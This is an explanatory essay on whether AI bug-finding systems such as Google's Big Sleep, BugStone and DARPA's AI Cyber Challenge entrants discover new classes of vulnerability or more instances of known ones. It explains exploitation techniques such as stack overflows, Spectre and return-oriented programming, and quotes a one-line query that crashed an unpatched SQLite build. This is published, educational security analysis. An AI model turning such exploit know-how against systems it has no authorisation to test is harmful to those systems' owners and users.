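# Do AI vulnerability-discovery systems find new kinds of bugs or more of the known kinds?

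## What counts as a new kind of bug?

AI vulnerability-discovery systems are programs that use large language models to search software for security flaws. Many are agents, meaning that the model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a debugger or a code browser. Since 2024, Google, teams in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and AI companies such as Anthropic have reported finding flaws in widely used software with these systems. In 2026, Anthropic reported thousands of candidate vulnerabilities from a single model, Mythos Preview (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, 2026).

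These totals don't show whether the flaws belong to types that people had already described. A flaw can be new because nobody had reported it, even if programmers have been making the same mistake for forty years. It can also be new in the much stronger sense that nobody knew such a mistake was possible. There are several degrees of novelty between these two, and whether AI systems have found anything new depends heavily on which one is meant.

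### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce, such as a rule that bank customers cannot read each other's statements. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability does not automatically provide an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an input that crashes a program may give an attacker no useful control over it, and that an exploit that works in a test set-up may fail against a hardened target. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows a reported flaw is real, which is a lower bar than exploiting it.

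A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it, so it can still be of a known type. A high price doesn't imply a new type either. Pesoli and colleagues cite press reports that Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and they attribute such prices to exclusive, working access to the phone.

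Individual flaws and types of flaw have separate public lists. A CVE record gives one disclosed vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2017-5715. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a catalogue of weakness types maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that can contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a particular exploitable flaw that results from a weakness. Alec Summers, who leads the CWE programme at MITRE, describes the relation as one-to-many, since a single type of mistake can cause many hundreds of vulnerabilities across products.

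Researchers automated part of the search for bugs long before language models. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. It requires an oracle, a check that decides whether a test has exposed a bug. The simplest oracle is a crash, but a program that writes one byte outside its proper memory will often keep running. A sanitizer catches some of the errors that don't cause a crash. It is code added for testing that stops the program when a particular kind of error occurs, such as reading outside a buffer. Somebody has to know about that kind of error before writing a sanitizer for it. Some flaws are also hard for an automatic oracle to detect. For example, if a shop's website accepts an order for minus three books, the software may run without any error. MITRE makes this point about what programmers call business logic, where telling a bug from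 legitimate behaviour requires knowledge of the organisation's own rules.

### One overflow, five degrees of novelty

Suppose a C program asks for a user's name and copies the answer into a 64-character stretch of memory, called a buffer, without checking the answer's length. The buffer may be on the stack, the memory where a running function keeps its local variables. The return address, which records where the processor should continue when the function ends, is stored nearby. A long enough name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites that address. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can then make the processor run the attacker's own instructions. This technique dates back to at least 1996, when the hacker Aleph One published the standard tutorial on it, *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*.

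Suppose the maintainers fix the name field, and a researcher then finds the same unchecked copy on the password-reset page, where somebody had pasted the old code. The second bug is a variant, which means it repeats elsewhere the mistake behind a particular earlier bug. Variants are easier to find because the earlier fix shows what to look for.

A new instance needs no such predecessor. For example, an unrelated photo viewer, written by other programmers, might copy picture titles into a buffer without checking their length. Nobody would have reported that flaw before, but its type is thoroughly documented. In its copy of the catalogue entry for stack-based buffer overflows, *CWE-121*, the vulnerability database GCVE counts 5,701 vulnerabilities that refer to this type.

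A new combination joins documented weaknesses in a way that nobody had described before. Suppose the program calculates how much memory to set aside for the name, but the result exceeds the largest number the machine can hold and comes out far too small. This integer overflow then causes a buffer overflow. The pairing isn't new, because it is common enough that MITRE gave it its own entry, CWE-680. Now suppose a time-zone error reactivates an expired account, whose stored name dates from an older version of the program that allowed longer names, and the old name overflows the new buffer. This technically counts as a new combination, but it would teach the defenders of other programs very little. Any chain of flaws is unique if described in enough detail, so the label is more meaningful when the same combination could plausibly occur in other programs.

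A new technique is a previously undescribed way to reach or exploit the same weakness, such as an overflow caused by a missing check. For example, an operating system can defeat the attack in Aleph One's tutorial by blocking instructions placed on the stack from running. If an attacker then found a way to take control without placing any instructions there, a great many old overflows would become dangerous again. That technique could matter far more in practice than finding another unreported overflow.

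A new class of bug would have to involve something other than the overflow. Suppose the programmer has added a correct length check and no character is ever written outside the buffer, but an attacker can still learn what is in the neighbouring memory. This would be a new class if no catalogue, paper or advisory had described the kind of weakness responsible, and if it recurred in unrelated systems rather than being an oddity of one product. Roughly this happened in January 2018, when Spectre was disclosed.

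### Spectre and the choice of level

On 4 January 2018 the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note on two newly disclosed attacks on processors, Meltdown and Spectre. The note, CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), gives the first form of Spectre the name "bounds check bypass". The catalogue entry that now covers such flaws, MITRE's *CWE-1420*, illustrates it with two lines of C:

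`if (x < array1_size)`
`y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];`

The first line correctly checks that the position `x` lies inside `array1` before the program reads from it. To save time, modern processors predict the result of such a check and run the next instructions early. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, it reads a byte from beyond the end of `array1` and uses the byte's value to choose which part of `array2` to fetch. When it discovers the error, it discards the result but leaves the fetched part of `array2` in its cache, the small fast memory that holds recently fetched data. An attacker can then work out the secret byte by measuring which part of `array2` loads quickly, even though a reader could not point to any mistake in the source code.

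Whether a bug counts as a new kind can depend on the level of the CWE hierarchy used to classify it. At the top are pillars, which describe mistakes in the most abstract terms, such as "Incorrect Calculation". Below them are classes, then bases, then variants. MITRE distinguishes these three lower levels by how many of five dimensions (behaviour, property, technology, language and resource) an entry specifies. A class typically specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five. In CWE, "variant" means a narrow type of weakness, not a repeat of a particular earlier bug, and "class" means a level of the hierarchy and implies nothing about novelty.

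Here is where the 64-character overflow and Spectre fall on that ladder:

| CWE level | The buffer overflow | Spectre |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-664, Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime | CWE-664, the same entry |
| Class | CWE-119, operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer | CWE-669, Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres |
| Base | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | CWE-1420, Exposure of Sensitive Information during Transient Execution |
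| Variant | CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow | None; the more specific entries are also base-level |

At the top level of the CWE hierarchy, Spectre is the same kind of bug as a forgotten length check. That is an absurd way to judge novelty, and MITRE warns against using the top-level entry, *CWE-664*, to classify real vulnerabilities. One level down, Spectre still fits an entry that existed before it was known. Only the base level had no matching entry in January 2018. People can nearly always show that a finding is old by choosing a broader category, and they can show that it is new by adding detail until nothing matches.

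Checking whether a base-level CWE entry exists is not enough to tell whether a kind of bug is new, because people write the entry for a new class after somebody has found it. MITRE added *CWE-1037*, a first attempt at such an entry, on 29 March 2018, with Spectre and Meltdown as its examples. It describes a processor optimisation that removes or alters a protection the programmer had built in. More than four years later, hardware specialists were still reviewing how well the catalogue covered such flaws. Scott Constable of Intel submitted CWE-1420 in September 2023, and MITRE published it on 29 February 2024, six years after Spectre and Meltdown were disclosed. Constable describes a two-year effort that also involved AMD, Arm and other firms. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Microarchitecture Vulnerabilities*, the contributors worked backwards from every publicly disclosed vulnerability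 of this sort to establish the root causes.

The labels on individual CVE records are an even worse guide to novelty. NIST's *CVE-2017-5715*, the change record for one of the Spectre flaws in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that NIST changed the flaw's label from CWE-200, a broad entry for exposed information, to CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy". GCVE's copy of the record for the bounds-check form of Spectre, updated in May 2026, still carries CWE-203. Both labels are older than Spectre, so anyone who judged novelty by counting labels would have classified one of the most surprising discoveries in computer security as a routine information leak. The same could happen to a surprising discovery by an AI system.

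New catalogue entries can mislead in the opposite direction, because a weakness can be new to the list without being newly discovered. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new to the list. One addition covers hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the synthesised circuit, and MITRE credits the working group behind it with filling an identified gap in coverage.

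Spectre could also be ranked lower than a new class. Constable notes that the original exploit combined two hardware optimisations, branch prediction and data caching, and researchers had been extracting secrets from cache timing for more than a decade. In the first week of 2018, a careful reader could have called it a brilliant new combination. The better argument for calling it a class is that it recurred. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and related flaws kept appearing. A Linux check that MITRE reproduces in the entry reports a dozen named processor bugs, from Meltdown to Retbleed. But that evidence took years to build up, so any recent discovery, by a person or a machine, will lack it at first.

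### What people have found

The catalogue cannot settle the matter by itself, so the history of acknowledged discoveries is worth having alongside it. Five are especially well known.

In December 1998 a researcher known as rain.forest.puppy described what is now called SQL injection in "NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities", an article in the magazine *Phrack*. Many websites built database queries by inserting a visitor's text into a prepared command. Developers assumed the text would be a value, not part of a command, but a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL, the language of the database, could change the command and ask for every customer's details. SQL injection was a class of bug because the same mistake appeared on sites that shared no code.

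Format-string attacks followed in September 1999, when Tymm Twillman posted an exploit for the file server ProFTPD to the Bugtraq mailing list. Printing functions in C take a template in which codes beginning with a percent sign stand for values to fill in. If a program uses a visitor's text as the template, the visitor can supply the codes, including one that writes to memory. This too was a class of bug, and programmers had assumed that printing text was harmless. Barton Miller and two students at the University of Wisconsin had already crashed a command shell through this kind of mistake while testing reliability for their 1990 paper *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, which introduced fuzzing. They recorded the crash as a reliability fault. Automated testing therefore found an instance about nine years before anyone presented the mistake as a general way to attack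 programs.

HTTP request smuggling dates from 2005, when Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin of the security company Watchfire published a paper of that name. Web traffic often passes through an intermediary before it reaches the server. If a request specifies two conflicting lengths for itself, the intermediary may use one and the server the other, and the leftover text becomes the start of the next request, possibly another user's. The name describes an attack, but it counts as a class of bug because the underlying weakness is that two programs differ on where a request ends. Defenders had assumed that both programs would read a message the same way, and testing either one alone might not reveal the problem.

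A standard of novelty that excluded every idea with a forerunner would exclude return-oriented programming, a technique Hovav Shacham presented in 2007 in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*. By then operating systems could prevent a program from executing data, so an attacker could no longer overflow a buffer with new instructions and run them. In Shacham's technique, the attacker instead fills the stack with a list of addresses, each pointing to a few instructions already in the program or its libraries that end in a "return". Each return moves the processor on to the next address. With enough of these sequences, an attacker can carry out arbitrary computation. Designers of the earlier defence had assumed that attackers confined to existing code could do only limited damage. Shacham's technique still had forerunners, including Solar Designer's 1997 method of jumping to whole library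 functions and Sebastian Krahmer's 2005 work on borrowing chunks of code.

Paul Kocher and his colleagues published *Spectre Attacks* in January 2018, and speculative-execution attacks have been a recognised class since. Chip designers and programmers had assumed that work the processor discards leaves nothing behind for an attacker to read. CERT/CC credits Google's Project Zero, Graz University of Technology and the researcher Anders Fogh with the detailed descriptions of Meltdown and Spectre. Prompt injection, from 2022, would be a more recent example of a new class.

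These are publication dates, and someone may have known earlier. Pesoli and colleagues warn that public disclosures are an incomplete record of what governments, brokers and private laboratories know. The dates therefore show when a class or technique became public, which is the only kind of novelty outsiders can check, whether a person or an AI system made the discovery.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observes that most of the security issues found each year are variants or instances of known patterns, and that "discovering a novel vulnerability class is uncommon". CSET gives no count, so this is an informed judgement, but it fits the history above and the thousands of records under a single type of overflow. CSET also notes that researchers often deliberately look for more examples of known types. Their findings therefore partly reflect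 what they choose to search for, and the same is true of an AI system whose builders direct it at memory errors. Pesoli and colleagues add that tools built around a known class of bug can look more capable while the range of what they can discover shrinks.

It is therefore fair to compare an AI system with human researchers, most of whom never find a new class of bug. Because new classes are found so rarely, even a long run of bugs of known types may be only weak evidence that a system can't find a new one.

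## How does Google's Big Sleep search, and what has it found?

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that searches source code for vulnerabilities. In the work Google has described in most detail, the agent starts from an earlier bug or a recent code change, looks for something similar, and succeeds if it makes the program crash. Each of these choices steers it towards known kinds of flaw, so its findings are hard to judge on their own.

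### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Project Zero, a Google vulnerability research team, started work in mid-2023 on a framework called Naptime. Two of its researchers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), write that the project focused on automating variant analysis, the search for bugs that resemble an earlier one.

Naptime gives a language model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and the places that refer to it. A Python interpreter does exact calculations and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program and can pause it to show its variables' values. A reporter lets the model signal that it has succeeded or given up. A separate controller then tests any claim of success, typically by checking whether the program crashes. The researchers compile the target with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors.

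Glazunov and Brand call this "perfect verification" and treat it as a design principle, because people and models who judge written bug reports can accept vague but plausible explanations. The drawback is that a flaw counts only if it triggers the check. Naptime targeted C and C++ programs, where such a check mainly catches memory errors.

The researchers tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta made of small synthetic programs with planted flaws. Meta's team had shown each model a whole source file and required an answer without any reasoning, and the best score on the buffer-overflow tasks was 0.05. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with a single attempt per task and 1.00 with up to 20 attempts. On a harder set of memory-corruption tasks, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. However, some of those programs had an unintended crash that was very easy to trigger, and GPT-4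 Turbo's score fell to 0.55 once the researchers removed it.

GPT-4 Turbo was among the models Meta had already tested, so most of the improvement on the overflow tasks came from tools, room to reason and repeated attempts. A poor result can therefore reflect the method rather than the model. Glazunov and Brand were also cautious about the good results. Every program in the benchmark contained a bug that command-line input could reach, whereas much of real security research is working out where to look.

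### Variant analysis, step by step

By November 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Project Zero gives two reasons for preferring variant analysis to an open-ended search. First, attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that vendors had already patched, which suggested that fuzzing was missing these variants and that people could find them with reasonable effort. Second, the task suited the language models of the time. An agent told only to find a vulnerability must search the whole program with no particular mistake to look for, while an earlier bug gives it a concrete starting theory that "there is probably another similar one somewhere".

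For their first large experiment on real software, the researchers chose SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine in which a team at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had recently found a less serious bug. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. They then gave the agent the text of each change, along with the developers' explanatory message, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. One run, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, went like this:

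1. The starting change concerned queries on virtual tables, which are tables that SQLite reads through special code instead of from ordinary storage. It altered the handling of conditions shared between the two sides of an OR.
2. The agent proposed that SQLite might still mishandle some of these conditions, and it picked out two functions as likely places for the error.
3. It read those functions and the code around them.
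4. It ran a modified version of the test that came with the change. This failed because the test needed an extension missing from that build of SQLite, so the agent searched for another virtual table and settled on `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers.
5. A query on that table crashed the program in a third function. The agent then worked out the cause and wrote a short query that triggered it directly.

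The agent's theory was vague until the crash, and the bug it found differed slightly from the one it had been looking for. Google Project Zero says this is also common when people do variant analysis, because studying one bug often leads a researcher to others nearby.

### The SQLite underflow of 2024

When a query contains a condition such as "start = 5", SQLite stores the number of the column it applies to in a field called `iColumn`. Columns are numbered from zero. If the condition applies to the ROWID, an identifier that SQLite keeps for each row, `iColumn` holds −1, a special value that programmers call a sentinel. Any function that uses `iColumn` as a column number has to handle −1 separately.

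The function `seriesBestIndex`, which belongs to `generate_series`, did not. These are the lines that matter:

`iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;`
`assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );`
`aIdx[iCol] = i;`

The value of `SERIES_COLUMN_START` is 1, so a condition on the ROWID makes `iCol` equal to −1 − 1, or −2. The last line then writes to position −2 of `aIdx`, an array on the stack whose positions run from 0 to 6. This is a stack buffer underflow, meaning a write to memory just before the buffer. In Project Zero's tests the write overwrote half of a pointer that the program used moments later, which an attacker could probably have exploited. The agent's final query was only one line long:

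`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The middle line of the code is an assertion, a condition the developers believed would always be true. The agent's build enforced assertions, so the program stopped at that line. A release build would have skipped the check and gone on to make the bad write. The oracle here was therefore a rule that SQLite's developers had written. They received the report in early October 2024 and fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

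SQLite's developers and Google had both been fuzzing SQLite for years, so Google Project Zero looked into why nobody had caught the bug. The main reason was how the fuzzers were set up. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. The harness used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, did not include `generate_series`. Another harness contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that lacked the bug. A third set-up could have tested the right program, but apparently few people used it.

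The researchers ran that third set-up themselves, with a fuzzer called AFL. They made sure its example inputs contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, but it found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. AFL is guided by code coverage, so it favours inputs that reach code it hasn't run before. The faulty lines also run for ordinary queries, so reaching them gives AFL little indication that a condition on the ROWID would be dangerous.

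I'd be wrong to read this as a contest that the agent won outright.

The bug was in recent code that most fuzzers had never had a chance to reach, and AFL is poorly suited to SQL because most of the queries it generates are invalid. In 2024, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep.

This bug was a new instance on the scale of novelty set out earlier. An out-of-bounds write is the same base-level weakness as the overflow in the 64-character name field, and the danger of using a sentinel as an array position is easy to explain to any C programmer. The method was designed to find variants, but this bug seems slightly more independent. Google Project Zero describes it as only loosely related to the starting change, and the team's account doesn't show that the change had corrected the same mistake elsewhere.

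### CVE-2025-6965 and the attackers who got there first

Google's next well-known SQLite finding started very differently, with a flaw that attackers already knew about and were about to use, according to Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. She writes that Google's threat intelligence group, which she runs, identified the flaw together with Big Sleep. She believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. She doesn't give its CVE number, but *Big Sleep (Google Project Zero + DeepMind)*, an online profile of the system, identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-6965.

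The flaw came from storing a number in too small a space, according to Google's technical advisory, which Coopersmith (2025) reproduces in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list. When a query computes something like a sum or an average, SQLite keeps a numbered list of the columns involved. It calculated each number as a 32-bit integer but stored it as a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. In a query with more columns than that, the number 32,768 would become −32,768. SQLite later used this negative number as a position in an array and accessed memory outside the array.

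SQLite's summary mentions only a read past the end of an array. According to Google's advisory, one function reads from the wrong position and then writes to it, which corrupts memory and could let an attacker run code. The attacker would first need to make an application run SQL they had chosen. SQLite lists the fix in a version released on 28 June 2025, while Google records a report on that day and a fix on 30 June.

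Integer truncation and out-of-bounds access are long-documented weaknesses, and their combination closely resembles CWE-680, in which an integer overflow leads to a buffer overflow. The bug was therefore another new instance of a known kind, and Big Sleep wasn't the first to find it.

It is unclear how much of the search Big Sleep did by itself. Joyce does not disclose what the intelligence consisted of or what the agent received. She says a person in its place would have had to pore over two versions of open-source code to spot the vulnerability, which suggests that Google had already narrowed the search considerably. Knowing that a particular program has a flaw is a big advantage, even for an expert. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can help defenders who need to act quickly, but much weaker evidence of what it would find unprompted.

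### The public tracker

In August 2025 Google published a list of the first 20 vulnerabilities it attributed to Big Sleep. Google sorted them into high, medium and low impact, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that they came from a large-scale run and the agent found and reproduced them without human intervention. Google withheld the technical details while maintainers worked on fixes.

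The list had grown to 87 reported vulnerabilities, 82 of them fixed, by October 2026, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, a review led by researchers at the US standards agency NIST that has not yet been peer reviewed. The fix rate of 94% is almost the same as the 93% they give for Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021. For programmes that send reports to outside maintainers in bulk, they find rates of 5% to 26%. They warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the severity of their bugs, so the way Google sends its reports may not explain the gap. The fixes still suggest that maintainers considered those 82 bugs real.

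A fix rate is evidence that the bugs are real, and an impact rating is evidence that they matter, but neither identifies the type of weakness. A forgotten length check and a flaw of a kind nobody had seen before could both be rated high-impact. The two SQLite flaws are both out-of-bounds memory accesses, but two heavily publicised cases can't establish a percentage for all 87. The tracker's totals don't support a breakdown by weakness type, so they can't show that every entry is of a known type.

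It's FOSS reports that Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in the decoder for a format used by the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's maintainers complained about the workload, calling the report "CVE slop" and asking why such a rich company was sending volunteers problems without fixes. An agent can examine code that hardly anyone would spend a working day on, and it may find many unreported bugs there, but being in neglected code doesn't make them a new kind of bug.

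### Models that write the harness

Google has also used language models to improve fuzzing. The model writes the harness, and an ordinary fuzzer, rather than the model, searches for vulnerabilities.

Writing a harness by hand takes four steps: drafting it, getting it to compile, running it to find and correct obvious mistakes, and running it for longer and investigating any crashes. Google gave the first two steps to a model in August 2023 and had automated all four by November 2024. The resulting harnesses reached more than 370,000 lines of code that OSS-Fuzz had not previously covered, across 272 C and C++ projects. In the most extreme case, coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

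The new harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. The best known is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Google believes the flaw had been there for about two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The model's harness also exposed a bug in another project, cJSON, in a function that already had a human-written harness. A harness can run every line of a function without trying every combination of settings and inputs, so a second harness can find what the first one missed.

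These results are strong evidence that models can extend an existing search to new places, but weak evidence that they find new kinds of bug, because the fuzzer and its crash checks stayed the same. The 26 bugs are probably new instances of known kinds. Google doesn't give a weakness type for the OpenSSL flaw, and its age alone doesn't make it novel.

### One known bug, many places

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents BugStone, which takes variant analysis much further than Big Sleep does. BugStone turns the fix for one bug into a rule and then checks a whole codebase against it.

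BugStone's running example comes from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Drivers often call `create_singlethread_workqueue` to set up a queue of tasks. When memory is short, the call can fail and return NULL, an empty pointer, and a driver that tries to use this pointer may crash. A developer added the missing check to one driver in 2016. BugStone gives that fix to a language model, which writes a rule that programmers must check the returned value before using it. A conventional analysis program then lists the 197 places in the kernel that make the same call, and a model judges whether each one breaks the rule. The model flagged 10 places, and human reviewers agreed about four of them and considered three to be bugs like the original.

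At full scale, Wu and colleagues applied 135 rules to 148,664 pieces of kernel code and found 22,568 possible violations. They checked a random sample of 400 by hand and confirmed 246, or about 62%. Some violations were harmless in practice, for example because another function cleaned up after the error. They describe the 246 as previously unreported in their conclusion, but elsewhere they say kernel developers had already discussed several of the sampled bugs without merging a fix, so a few may not have been new even in that sense.

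The confirmed cases included 80 leaks of memory or other resources, 85 data type errors and 22 invalid pointers. The rules largely determine this mix, so its difference from Big Sleep's out-of-bounds writes doesn't show that the models have different strengths. Of the 135 rules, 111 require programmers either to check whether a call has failed or to clean up properly after an error. The results are variants in the strictest sense, since the rules come from earlier fixes.

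The same paper provides some of the best support for Google's decision to give its agent a starting point. Wu and colleagues showed models pairs of code samples, one with a bug and one with the bug fixed, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. Meta's Llama 4 scored 17.3% when asked whether the code had bugs, and 79.1% when given the relevant rule. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 37.3% to 83.1%. The test shows how much a hint can help, but not how a full agent would do without one, because the models were given isolated functions and no debugger.

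### What the methods leave untested

BugStone could not report a new class of bug even if its model could recognise one, because the model only decides whether a piece of code breaks a given rule. A model that writes fuzzing harnesses is less restricted, since an unfamiliar kind of mistake might well cause a crash, as a format-string bug did in the fuzzing experiments of 1990. Someone would still have to investigate the crash and notice that the kind of mistake behind it was new.

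Big Sleep has more freedom than either. In the 2024 run, it abandoned a failed test, chose another part of SQLite and found a bug that its starting change had not described. This flexibility suggests that the underlying model could find bugs outside the pattern it was given. But the starting change still determined which part of the program it read first, and only a crash counted as success. A design like this will mostly return familiar memory errors, whether or not the model can find other kinds of bugs.

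An experiment could run the same agent on the same version of SQLite with and without a code change to start from, and accept evidence other than a crash. Google Project Zero's account of the 2024 find reports no such comparison. Project Zero also based its case for variant analysis on what language models could do that year, and the models of 2026 are far more capable.

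## What could DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show, and what did it show?

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) planted bugs in real programs, so they could count what the competing systems missed as well as what they found. Big Sleep's published finds don't show what it missed. Researchers later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted bugs, and the AI systems had reached a good number that this fuzzer did not. But the planted bugs imitated known kinds of mistake, so the results are very weak evidence on whether such systems can find a new kind.

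### From semifinal to final

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. In its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, machines found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs on a purpose-built platform. AIxCC moved to open-source software that hospitals, utilities and others rely on, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winner, Team Atlanta.

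Forty-two teams entered the challenge. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who managed the programme at DARPA, says the competitors' systems found 22 of 59 planted bugs and patched 15 at the semifinal in August 2024. The systems also found one real bug, in C code.

Seven teams reached the 2025 final, where their systems had to work for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its authors include contest organisers and members of three finalist teams, so they had unusually good access to the data but are not independent. The paper reports that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

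The organisers set 53 challenges and scored 48 of them. The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects in C or Java. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 16 of the scored challenges, a system had to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it received a change to the code and had to find bugs that the change introduced or exposed, much as Google gives Big Sleep a recent change to start from.

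A system earned one or two points for proving a vulnerability with an input that triggered a detectable failure, and three to six points for a patch. It could also earn up to one point for judging whether a bug report was valid, and gain or lose up to seven points depending on whether it grouped the evidence about a bug correctly. The value of a proof or patch fell by half between the start of a challenge and its deadline, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score. The organisers set these weights by how much work each answer would save a developer, so a patch was worth more than a proof.

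Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, while the security company Trail of Bits scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably contributed to the failure of the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori. Both systems scored little in the second half of the contest. The ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which design was best at finding bugs.

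### Known mistakes by design

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a "harness-reachable crash", meaning a crash that can be triggered by an input to one of the fuzzing harnesses. DARPA applied the same rule to real bugs that nobody had planted. A flaw that exposed one user's data to another would have earned no points unless a sanitizer or another check turned it into a crash.

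The scoring had no bonus for novelty. Finding an unfamiliar kind of bug that caused a crash would have earned a team one or two points, the same as finding a forgotten length check, so a team that wanted to win had no reason to spend its budget looking for unfamiliar kinds.

The planted bugs were even less likely to be of a new kind. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. They avoided reusing old bugs, which a language model might have seen during training. A few of the planted bugs were real zero-days that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges. The 63 bugs covered 34 CWE types, including memory corruption, path traversal (making a program open a file outside the permitted folder) and command injection (making it run an attacker's commands). DARPA had also linked every planted bug in the semifinal to at least one CWE type.

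The six competition bugs in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, illustrate this. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described them in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). In one, new code copied a line from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. This is the same kind of overflow as in the 64-character name field, except that the buffer was on the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. Another was a format-string bug. A third involved an array of the seconds in a minute, which the code would overrun during a leap second. The other three, in code for invented protocols such as "totallyfineprotocl", were uses of a NULL pointer.

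Stenberg considered the bugs "rather straight forward" and thought future contests should make them harder. He was also puzzled by a fifth curl challenge, which was listed as having no vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the challenges contained no planted bug and served only as places to look for real ones, which probably explains the listing.

The teams' designs narrowed the search further. Four of the seven (Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish) advised their agents on how to trigger particular CWE types. Some systems also searched for functions on a prepared list of dangerous ones, such as those that run commands. This was sensible in a contest full of documented weaknesses, but it directed most of the agents' effort towards those weaknesses.

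### Reconciling the counts

In August 2025, Carney announced that the finalists had found 54 of 70 planted bugs, or 77%. The organisers later determined that there had been only 63 planted bugs, and Zhang and colleagues give the same count. The corrected press release, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), still lists 54 bugs found, which raises the rate to 86%. The systems patched 43 of the 63, or 68%. (The release describes this as 68% of the bugs identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%.)

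DARPA contrasts the 86% with the semifinal's 37%. Models and systems had improved in the year between the rounds, but the rounds used different bugs, projects and rules, so the rise doesn't measure how much they improved.

The number of real bugs is less certain. DARPA reported 18 in 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, and said maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C bugs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real bugs in 10 projects. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its figure while it was still reporting the bugs to maintainers, so later confirmations could account for some of the increase. The two counts may also use different rules for deciding when two crashes come from the same bug. Teams often found the same bugs. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists six zero-days, four of which other teams also found.

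These 25 bugs are the part of the contest most relevant to novelty, because nobody chose their types in advance. However, the totals don't show what types they were. Zhang and colleagues leave the details out of both their paper and the accompanying data because attackers could exploit bugs that maintainers haven't yet fixed.

The rules and languages allow a rough guess at the kinds of bugs found. To score as a discovery, a real bug had to cause a detectable crash. Java checks every array access as the program runs, so the Java bugs are unlikely to be memory overwrites of the kind Big Sleep found in SQLite. They are more likely to let an input exhaust time or memory, or reach a dangerous function. They could conceivably include a new class, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues claim one.

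### The same bugs against a plain fuzzer

All seven systems ran fuzzers as well as language models, so finding 54 planted bugs doesn't show that the language models were necessary. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer by itself on each harness that could reach a planted bug, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it. The runs took 8,906 CPU-hours in total.

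| Language | Planted bugs | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by AI systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
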